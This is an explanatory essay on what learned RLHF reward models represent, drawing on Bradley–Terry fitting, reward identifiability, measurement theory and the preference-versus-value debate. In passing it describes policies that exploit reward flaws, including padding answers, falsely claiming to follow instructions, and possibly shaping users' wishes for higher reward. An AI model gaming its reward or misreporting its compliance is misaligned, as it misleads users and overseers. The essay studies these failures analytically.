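# Whether a learned reward reflects human values or the distribution of its training data

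## How a reward is learned from human judgements

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores what an AI system has done or written. Developers fit it to human judgements, most often about which of two answers is better, and then train the system to produce answers that score highly. They rely on human judgements because nobody can write a formula for a good poem or a tactful reply, but most people can pick the better of two. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was used in training ChatGPT, Claude and many other chat assistants.

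Researchers do not agree on what a learned reward function represents. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls RLHF the "canonical approach for aligning large language models with human values". In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) chose the name "reward model" because it suits a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values". The difference matters because the fitted function depends on which answers the judges saw, which environment they watched behaviour in, and which model the training started from. These have little to do with anyone's values, so the dependence may undermine the view that a reward model represents human values.

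### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by trial and error. For example, a robot might carry coffee from a kitchen to an office. At any moment the robot is in some *state*: in the kitchen, in the hallway, in the office, or standing over a spilled cup. In each state it can take certain *actions*. From the kitchen it can take the stairs, which lead to the office in one move but cause a spill one time in five, or the ramp, which leads safely to the hallway, one move from the office. The *transition dynamics* of the environment are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state.

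A *reward function* assigns each step a number, with higher numbers for better steps. For example, reaching the office might earn 10, a spill −20 and everything else 0. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the ramp". A language model's policy is its distribution over responses to a prompt.

We compare policies by their *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the ramp returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the stairs return 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so the ramp is the optimal policy here.

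### Why learn a reward at all?

A developer could instead train the robot to copy what a skilled person does, without learning a reward, but the copied behaviour may no longer be best when the building changes. Suppose somebody carpets the stairs, and the robot now spills only one in a hundred of the drinks it carries there. The expected reward for taking the stairs becomes 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, which is higher than for the ramp. A robot with the reward function can work out that the stairs are now the better route, but one that has only learned to copy "take the ramp" will keep taking the ramp.

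*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the problem as finding the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses the example of driving, where the alternative to learning from demonstrations is to list everything a good driver does and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. It also quotes the claim for which Ng and Russell's paper is best known, that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The reward is succinct because three numbers describe the coffee errand in every building, while a policy needs an instruction for every state of each building. It is transferable because the same numbers still apply when there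 is carpet.

The 2026 textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still presents inverse reinforcement learning as the more generalisable alternative to mimicking an expert's actions.

But the claim is about the task's true reward, and a learner has only the reward it inferred. Ng and Russell themselves called degeneracy, in which many reward functions make the same observed policy optimal, a key issue. In the robot example, suppose an expert takes the ramp in the original building. With no penalty for a spill, the stairs return 8 and the ramp is still better. With a penalty of 200, the ramp is better by a wide margin. The demonstration fits either penalty, but the best route on carpeted stairs depends on which is correct. With no penalty, the carpeted stairs are worth 9.9 and are better than the ramp. With a penalty of 200, they are worth 7.9 and the ramp is better.

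Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from alternative policies. This gives a definite answer, but the preference comes from the designer rather than the expert. More demonstrations in the same environment do not resolve the ambiguity either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a single environment only partly identifies the reward, because some changes to the reward, such as potential shaping, do not affect the expert's behaviour there.

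### Scores from comparisons

Comparisons are easier for people to provide than demonstrations, because they require only judging answers, not doing the task well. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that somebody who cannot yet produce a good answer can often still pick one out from a pair.

Getting from "A is better than B" to a number for each takes an assumption about how judges choose. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference:

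P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the scores, one looks for those that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

loss = − sum over all comparisons of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Suppose judges compare three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. A wins 30 of its 40 comparisons with B, and B wins 20 of its 30 comparisons with C. Nobody compares A with C. If d is A's score minus B's, the part of the loss that involves A and B is −30 log σ(d) − 10 log σ(−d). This is smallest when σ(d) = 30/40, so the best d reproduces the observed win rate. That rate corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, which gives d = log 3 ≈ 1.10. By the same reasoning, B's score is higher than C's by log 2 ≈ 0.69. If C's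 score is set to 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The total loss is then 41.6, compared with 48.5 when all three scores are equal.

The fit also gives an answer about the pair nobody looked at. A leads C by 1.79 points, so the model implies that A would win six times in seven. That figure comes entirely from the assumption. If judges did compare the two and A won only half the time, no three scores could reproduce all the win rates, and the fit would settle on a compromise that depends on how often each pair came up, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

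Now add 5 to every score, so that A has 6.79, B has 5.69 and C has 5. Every difference is what it was, so every predicted probability is too, and the loss is still 41.6. No quantity of comparisons can tell the two sets of scores apart. The zero point of a reward model therefore means nothing by itself, and a score of 5 is neither good nor bad until one knows what else scores 5. (Doubling the scores is another matter. It would have A beating B nine times in ten, and the data have it winning three times in four.)

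A real reward model is a single network with billions of parameters shared across all its scores, and it will produce a score for any text. Most of the texts it later scores are ones that no judge saw.

### The steps of learning from human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. The paper is old by the field's standards, but its unusually full account shows who decided what at each step.

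Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from customers trying earlier versions of it in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface, and hired labellers wrote the rest. OpenAI left out prompts from customers who used the models in their own products and took at most 200 from any one user. The resulting dataset was over 96% English. The labellers, about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had chosen with a screening test, also wrote good answers to some of the prompts. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers to about 13,000 prompts, which produced the starting model for the later stages of training.

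Next, models generated several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a labeller ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The researchers took most of the responses from the fine-tuned models and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Labellers therefore never saw the kinds of answer that none of these models write, however highly they would have ranked them.

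Labellers' judgements also depend on their instructions. During training the team gave priority to helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could reasonably judge the same pair in opposite ways under the two sets of instructions. The interface matters too. Lambert notes that some interfaces allow ties, while the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of Claude forced a choice. Buyers of such data also discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want.

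To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and a response. They used the Bradley–Terry loss over all the pairs from each ranking. Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so they had to choose the zero point themselves, and they set it at the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations.

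The last step is to optimise the policy. The starting model receives a prompt from a further set of 31,000, writes a response and gets a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each episode ends after one response, so the transition dynamics that mattered so much to the robot hardly come into it. No human labels anything at this stage. The policy can wander towards responses unlike any in the comparisons, where the scores are guesses, so the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

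objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( new probability of y / starting probability of y ) ]

The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler* (KL) *divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Raheja and Pochhi give the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

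Suppose the starting model writes the three responses from before, A, B and C, 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. With β = 1, their multipliers are 6, 2 and 1, so the new policy writes A 52% of the time, B 26% and C 22%. Halving β raises A to 81%. Adding 5 to every score still changes nothing, because it increases all three multipliers by the same factor. But the starting model strongly affects the result. A response that it writes once in a million times needs a score of about 14 to become common, while A, the winner of the comparisons, has a score of 1.79. The trained policy therefore depends on both the reward and the starting model, and a developer sets the balance by choosing β.

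Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's responses and fitting the reward model again. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### How developers use reward models now

Fitted preference models now provide a smaller share of rewards than they did in 2022. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two sources of reward besides human feedback. For mathematics and code, a program can check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria, and have a language model judge a response against each one and combine the results into a score. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a Chinese open-weight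 model, describes using checkable rewards where they exist and, elsewhere, rubric scores that the model gives its own outputs.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or instruction following, with "reward models tailored to specific success criteria", and then merging the experts into one model. According to *what deepseek v4 says about training platforms*, a reading of that report by the vendor Fireworks AI, DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, for tasks that are hard to verify and uses the model being trained as the judge.

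Comparisons are still common, though. Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", and that almost everyone who trains on them still reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response for the Bradley–Terry loss. That leaves the fitted reward to score tone, tact and taste, where the claim that it represents human values is hardest to support.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation*, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself. Raheja and Pochhi explain that this method inverts the solution above. If the best policy is the starting model reweighted by e^(r/β), then the reward r equals β times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the starting one, plus a constant for each prompt. The system still has a learned reward, which depends in the same way on who compared which responses.

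A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still be a poor guide for training. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared several rubric-based reward models by how well they predicted preference labels and by the results of training a policy with them. With one training method, the most accurate of the models that judge responses in pairs produced a policy that claimed to have followed instructions. That policy scored lower than the one it was trained from on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

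## What it would mean for a reward model to represent human values

The worry about learned rewards amounts to a short argument:

1. Human values fix any representation of them, up to differences that do not matter.
2. A learned reward also depends on how developers sampled the data, in ways that do matter.
3. So a learned reward does not represent human values.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose two companies hire the same judges, show them different pairs of answers, and end up with reward models that rank many answers in opposite orders. The judges' values were the same, so something else made the models differ, and under the first premise that can't happen to models that represent values. How often it does happen is a question for theorems and experiments on sampling. But the argument also depends on what "represent" means and on which differences matter.

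*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. The papers were found by following citations to four well-known works on learning from human feedback, so a high share for preferences was to be expected. Lambert and colleagues point out that the word "value" adds to the confusion, because in reinforcement learning it also means the reward an algorithm calculates it can expect from a state onwards. Here, human values are the things people care about and think worth pursuing, such as honesty, health or keeping a promise.

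### Four meanings of "represents"

The least demanding meaning is *prediction*, which requires only that the model's scores predict which answer judges will choose on data like its training data. Developers routinely measure this. *DualEval* (2026) reports results for two reward models on pairs of answers where people clearly preferred one. A proprietary model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time for coding questions and 88% for mathematics, while a public model did so 57% and 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

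*Ordering* is a stricter standard. For any two answers, the reward model should give the higher score to the one that people's values favour, whether or not a judge ever saw the pair. Its scores may still differ from an ideal set in their zero point or units.

A reward that *tracks* human values would change if those values changed. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C shows the correct figure in a room kept at 20 °C, but it isn't measuring the temperature. Similarly, a formula might happen to rank answers as people do today, but keep the same ranking after they changed their minds.

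Finally, developers need *guidance*. A system that chooses by the reward in new situations should choose well by the standard of people's values.

A reward model can predict human judgments perfectly and still give poor guidance. Suppose judges of medical answers care only about factual errors and deduct one point for each. A company shows them four answers, and the longer ones happen to contain fewer errors. Its reward model learns to score an answer by dividing its word count by 50 and subtracting 4.

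| Answer | Words | Errors | Judges' score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | 50 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| In the data | 100 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| In the data | 150 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| In the data | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, short and correct | 60 | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| New, long and wrong | 400 | 6 | −6 | 4 |

The two columns of scores agree on the four answers in the data, so the word counter predicts every win rate exactly, and further comparisons of the same answers would never reveal that it only counts words. It scores the long, wrong answer in the new pair 6.8 points higher than the short one, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to pad its answers, even though the judges would choose the short answer more than 99 times in 100.

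The word counter also fails at tracking. Judges who did not mind errors and just liked long answers could have made exactly the same choices, so the fitted reward would be the same for two groups with very different values.

Real data are rarely confounded so neatly, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds the same gap in work on policies that exploit flaws in their reward. Percentages like those for coding and mathematics are therefore direct evidence about prediction and only indirect evidence about the rest.

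### Which differences matter

Two representations can differ without either being wrong. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers, for example, show different numbers in the same room. Measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent things, classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual definitions.

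On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any strictly increasing change is harmless. The standard example is mineral hardness, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists in its summary of Stevens's classification of scales. Geologists could replace the numbers 1 to 10 with their squares and lose no information. On an *interval* scale, the sizes of differences also carry information, so the only permitted changes are positive affine ones, which have the form ax + b with a greater than zero. An example is converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, where a is 1.8 and b is 32.

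These rules determine which statements are meaningful. The ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. 90 °F is twice 45 °F, but in Celsius the same temperatures are 32.2° and 7.2°. The ratio between two temperature differences is the same on both scales. A rise of 45 °F is three times a rise of 15 °F, and in Celsius the rises are 25° and 8.3°, which is still three times. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* states the general principle that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

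How a reward model is used determines whether only the order of its scores matters or also the size of the gaps between them. If a system writes sixteen answers and keeps the one with the top score, only the order matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that for uses like this, it is enough to learn some increasing function of the true reward. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters too, because training averages scores over everything the policy might write.

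The comparisons do not determine which scale to use for that average. The responses A, B and C had fitted scores of 1.79, 0.69 and 0. They could instead be given strengths of 6, 2 and 1, with each response's chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's total strength, so that A beats B with probability 6/8. The strengths are the exponentials of the scores, so both versions make the same predictions and fit people's choices equally well. But they can rank policies differently. A policy that writes A 30% of the time and C 70% averages 0.54 on the scores, which is worse than the 0.69 from always writing B. On the strengths it averages 2.5, which is better than B's 2.

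*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some researchers in educational testing make the same complaint about fitted scales, which they consider convenient but not meaningful in themselves.

Choices between gambles would determine a person's utilities once a zero and a unit are chosen. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, then some *utility function* represents them, meaning that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The axioms require, among other things, that the person can compare any two gambles and that their preferences never form a cycle. The function is also unique up to positive affine changes. To see why, suppose the person prefers A to B and B to C, and give C a utility of 0 and A a utility of 1. If the person is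 indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, the utility of B must be p. With other values u(A) and u(C) for the endpoints, the utility of B must be u(C) + p × (u(A) − u(C)), which is the original utility multiplied by one constant and shifted by another.

Reward models instead get their units from Bradley–Terry scores, which measure how reliably judges pick one answer over another, and reliability can differ from importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the gap in scores is large, though few people would risk much to avoid the mistake. *AnyRank* (2026), which is about ranking policies by their performance, gives an example in which the policy that wins more often has the lower average score. One policy earns 1 on 70% of its attempts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7,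 while another averages 0.85 with little variation. The first policy wins about 70% of their contests, so a Bradley–Terry ranking puts it first, and more data only increase the statistical confidence in that ranking.

Economists have long disagreed about whether utilities inferred from gambles mean anything when no risk is involved. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility without risk "a meaningless concept". *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the usual division between ordinal and interval scales is too blunt, and points out that psychologists, economists and doctors routinely average scores that are officially only ordinal. Reward might likewise fall between the two, so that one could trust that a gap of eight points matters more than a gap of one without believing that it matters eight times as much.

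Reward models can rank the same replies differently, and no order-preserving change of scale removes that disagreement. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score ranged from about −30 in one model to 17 in another, which need not matter, since the models may use different scales. But two models from the same developer also ranked the replies differently. One gave its highest scores to forms of "love", while the other put "freedom" first. Both scored some words for minority groups near the bottom.

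The ten models differed in size and starting model as well as in data, so that result may not support the premise about sampling. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) finds that the starting model affects the reward model even when the preference data are identical.

### Calibration, range and error

The premise that a representation of values must depend on values alone is too strict. The reading on a mercury thermometer depends on the temperature, but also on the width of the tube and where the maker put the marks. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so the reading is useless in colder air. People can still measure temperature with the thermometer because the maker checked it against known temperatures and they use it within its range. Similarly, a reward model calibrated on one set of comparisons might measure what people value for answers like those in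 the set.

A representation can contain mistakes and still be about something. A map with a bridge in the wrong place is still a map of the city, and the bridge's position counts as a mistake only because the map represents the city. A defender of reward models can therefore accept the whole premise about sampling and conclude only that learned rewards represent human values inaccurately in places.

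This defence needs a reason to count a faulty reward as a bad measure of values rather than a good measure of something else. The word counter, for example, is an excellent measure of length. (Philosophers of mind call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem.) Researchers can decide between the two by varying one thing at a time. If they add errors to an answer while keeping its length the same, the word counter's score does not change, so it is measuring length. The defence works for a reward that responds to the right thing within a certain range of cases and goes wrong outside it.

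The premise would be better limited to the claim that values determine their representation, apart from harmless differences, within the range where people use it. Even then, the argument has force because of how developers use reward models. Measuring the air's temperature does not push it towards temperatures at which the thermometer fails, but reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, and some of the highest scores belong to answers the reward model has overrated. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a way to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is calibrated.

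One tradition in psychometrics, the study of measuring minds and opinions, uses the strict premise as a test. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that Rasch measurement theory requires an instrument to work the same way regardless of the raters, the objects they rate and the items on the scale. The simplest Rasch model uses the same logistic curve as Bradley–Terry. If that curve describes the judges correctly, any set of pairs that links all the answers would give the same scores with unlimited data. Otherwise, the scores depend on which pairs are used. Independence from sampling is therefore too much to demand of every representation, but it is a good check on whether the measurement model fits.

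### Testing what a reward model measures

Psychometricians call the broader issue *construct validity*, which *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) defines as whether an instrument measures what it is claimed to measure. For reward models, this question applies to both the judges' labels and the network fitted to them.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) focus on the labels. They point out that learning from feedback assumes that each judge has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it. They think this is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but much less so for contested judgements. For example, one judge may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so asking each of them again would not reveal the difference, but a model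 fitted to their pooled choices measures neither quality. Some labels seem to measure nothing. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models, and they leave open whether filtering out such labels would improve one.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an open reward model, only one of which had trained on a public set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model tagged each text in the set for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the score. Being harmless lowered a text's score by 0.85 points in the version that had not trained on the comparisons and raised it by 2.09 in the version that had. The contribution of eloquence, which nobody meant to teach, fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

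This is some evidence of tracking, since the score moved towards what the labels were supposed to convey. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had kept the texts the same and changed only the judges' values.

The newer version of the reward model still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of pairs, including many that it had trained on. Some of these disagreements may come from mistakes in the labels rather than a failure to represent human values. A separate language model judging helpfulness and harmlessness agreed with the human label 86% of the time where both versions of the reward model had agreed with it, but only 34% of the time where both had disagreed. The language model and the reward model may share a bias. But if some of those labels were mistakes, a reward model that better represented the human judges' values would predict their recorded choices less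 accurately.

The usual benchmarks may not show whether a reward model represents human values. *RewardBench* ranks reward models by how often they give the better of two answers the higher score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compared such rankings with tests of social bias across 27 models and found that higher-ranked models were not always less biased.

### A reward or a training aid

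Some researchers would require a learned reward to be able to train a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that some learned rewards produced a good policy during their own training but could not reliably train a new one. They argue that a method with this result does not learn a reward function and is "at most" a technique for learning a policy from preferences, in which the reward aids training. On this view, there is little reason to ask what such a reward represents.

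History supports the view, because people originally argued for learning rewards on the grounds that they would transfer where copied behaviour would not. The view also fits the practice of companies that train a chat assistant and then no longer need the reward model. If only the assistant matters, people should ask whether its behaviour accords with human values, and claims about the reward model are irrelevant.

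But the test is harsher than it looks, because McKinney and colleagues started their new policies from random behaviour, in simulated control tasks and small grid-like worlds. Developers of chat assistants start from a model that already writes fluently, so a reward that is useless for judging gibberish may still be reliable for everything such a model is likely to write. Failure from a random start shows that a reward has a limited range, but the reward could still be accurate within that range. It would be more damaging if a reward failed to train a second policy from the same starting model as the first.

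### Preferences and values

A different objection would apply even to a perfect measure of preferences. According to a research brief from the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI, 2026), most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that behaviour that matches people's preferences will also match their values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the family of views around this assumption, which they call "preferentist".

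They argue that a preference carries little information because it ranks two options without giving the reason. It might record what somebody tends to choose, what they like, or what they judge best all things considered, and those can differ. Values such as honesty or health are richer because applying them takes reasoning. For example, to decide whether an act was helpful, one has to know what the other person was trying to do. People form preferences from reasons like these when they need them. A system that has only the resulting rankings will therefore struggle with new options, where it would need the reasons. In the table of medical answers, "because it has fewer errors" would have been more useful than any number of further choices among the same four answers.

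Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single number can represent several values. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such a person may be unable to rank the two, which differs from finding them equally good. Suppose they would choose each option half the time, even if moving came with a small bonus, but would choose moving with the bonus over moving without it 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores cannot fit these choices, because the first two comparisons make all three scores equal, while the third requires a gap of 2.9 points between moving with the bonus and moving without it.

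Defenders of utility functions answer that people with gaps in their preferences still have to choose, and if either choice is acceptable, a designer may fill the gap either way. On that reasoning, two reward models that settle the emigrant's dilemma differently could both represent the same values, and some of the dependence on sampling would be harmless. But the score doesn't show that there was a gap, so training on it gives an assistant no incentive to tell the user that the choice is hard.

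It is also unclear which preferences to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes them as layered, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and as partly formed by the process of eliciting them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one. A reward that tracked the passing want would capture a real preference, but most people would not call it the smoker's values. Tracking preferences is also less clearly desirable if the system can change what people want, because it could then earn a high reward by shaping their wishes to suit its behaviour.

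*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) claims that even coherent human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. This is a reason to align AI to something other than those preferences, but it doesn't show whether a reward model can represent them, because a model could represent bad preferences faithfully.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and they accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Outside such tasks, their objection does not need the premise about sampling to support the conclusion that learned rewards do not represent human values. Even if a company collected unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of answers, it would have only an ordering of the answers, without the reasons for it.

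## Which differences between rewards the data cannot reveal

Unlimited data about a person's choices would still fit many different reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which ones for most kinds of data developers use. The results bear on the premise that sampling affects a learned reward in ways that matter, because a difference that no data can reveal may also never affect what a system does.

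### Sorting rewards into groups

The expert who always takes the ramp with the coffee might put the penalty for a spill at 0, 20 or 200. For any source of data, such as this expert's behaviour, Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can find the right group, but it has no evidence that favours one function in the group over another. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*.

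A use of the reward also sorts functions into groups, according to the result that a developer would get from each. If the developer only wants the best route through this building, all three penalties give the same result, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. If the developer wants to know how much to spend on a cup that can't spill, they give different results. In general, let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce and g(R) the result that the developer wants. The use is safe if, for every pair of reward functions,

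f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same test can compare two sources of data. One source is more informative than another if it splits the other's groups into smaller ones.

### Changes that leave the data the same

A convenient way to describe a group is to list the changes that turn one member into another. The best known is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for any state where the task has ended. The reward for a step from s to s′ then becomes

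new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent can go from a start state to an end state directly, for a reward of 0.6, or through a middle state. The step to the middle pays 0 and the step from there to the end pays 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the middle has a potential of 10, and the other two states have a potential of 0.

| | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
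|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | + 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| Middle to end | 1 | + 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −9 |
| Start to end | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
| Return through the middle | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | | 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 |

The route through the middle returns 0.9 under both functions and the direct route returns 0.6, so the agent makes the same choice. Shaping adds reward when the agent enters the middle and subtracts reward when it leaves, and after discounting the two amounts cancel exactly. Over n steps, all the potentials cancel except those of the first and last states, so the return changes by γⁿΦ(last) − Φ(first). Over a complete run, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent started, so the agent's actions don't change it.

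This means that a single reward number does not show what a person values. The shaped function assigns 9 to reaching the middle and −9 to finishing, so someone inspecting it might conclude that the person loves the middle and dreads the end. Under the original function, only finishing has any value on that route. The two functions agree about every complete route, and the information they carry about what the person wants is in how they evaluate complete routes.

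*Successor redistribution* changes the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average. On the original stairs, the coffee robot's rewards of 10 for reaching the office and −20 for a spill average 4. Rewards of 5 and 0 have the same average. Every policy has the same average return under both, so an expert's choice of route can't distinguish them, although only one includes a penalty for spills. Carpeting the stairs would change the chance of a spill, and the best route would then depend on which rewards the robot had. Redistribution is possible only if the reward depends on an action's result as well as the action itself.

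*Masking* replaces the rewards of certain steps with any numbers. It does no harm if the steps are *unreachable*, such as the steps out of a basement that no route leads to. *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Rewards of 1 and −2 rank the robot's routes in the same order as 10 and −20.

Potential shaping, redistribution, positive scaling and masking of unreachable steps all preserve the full ranking of policies by average return. Developers have reason to care about the full ranking because training often ends with a policy that is good but not optimal. An *optimality-preserving* change only has to keep the same best actions. Formally, there must be a function Ψ, giving the new value of each state, such that for every action the average of the new reward plus γΨ(next state) is at most Ψ(present state), with equality only for the actions that were already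 best. Raising the spill penalty from 20 to 200 is one such change.

### What each kind of data fixes

The table below gives Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data from a single environment. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with how good the action is. A *maximum-entropy* expert balances earning reward against keeping its choices random. A *trajectory* is a complete run from a starting state, and a *fragment* is any stretch of behaviour. Noisy judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the total reward of each trajectory or fragment they compare, while noiseless judges always pick the one with the higher total. "Equal-start shaping" is potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential.

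| What the learner observes | Changes it cannot detect | Enough to find an optimal policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any optimality-preserving change | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| A maximum-entropy policy | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible steps | Yes |
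| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Equal-start shaping, masking of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling and masking of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of rewards and leaves 0 at 0 | Not always |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least equal-start shaping, positive scaling and masking of unreachable steps | Not always |
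| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | Equal-start shaping, positive scaling, masking of unreachable steps | Yes |

The last row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, with the return of a trajectory as its utility.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. With a spill penalty of 0, the ramp returns 9 and the stairs return 8, so a Boltzmann-rational expert with a noise scale of 1 would take the ramp 73% of the time. With a penalty of 20, the stairs return only 4, and the same expert would take the ramp 99.3% of the time. A perfect expert would take the ramp every time under either penalty, so its choices could not distinguish the two.

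Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer people's goals from sequences of decisions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their long-run values, so behaviour determines these differences but not the values themselves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes from this that expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to a potential for each state. Redistribution does not arise in that note's setting because rewards depend only on the state and the action.

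Combining two sources of data helps if each reveals differences between rewards that the other doesn't. The average return from each possible action would reveal potential shaping but not redistribution. The return of each trajectory would reveal redistribution, because it shows how much worse a delivery is when it ends in a spill, but it would not reveal all potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a combination always narrows the set of possible rewards, though they add that most sources seem to miss similar differences as long as the environment stays the same.

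These theorems leave very little ambiguity for chat assistants. No chance event follows the single response, so there is nothing to redistribute, and potential shaping only subtracts a constant from the scores of all the answers to a prompt. Like the 5 points added to the scores of A, B and C, this constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained policy. It can differ between prompts because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. If labellers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compared all the answers to every prompt, their choices would determine everything the developer needs to know about the reward.

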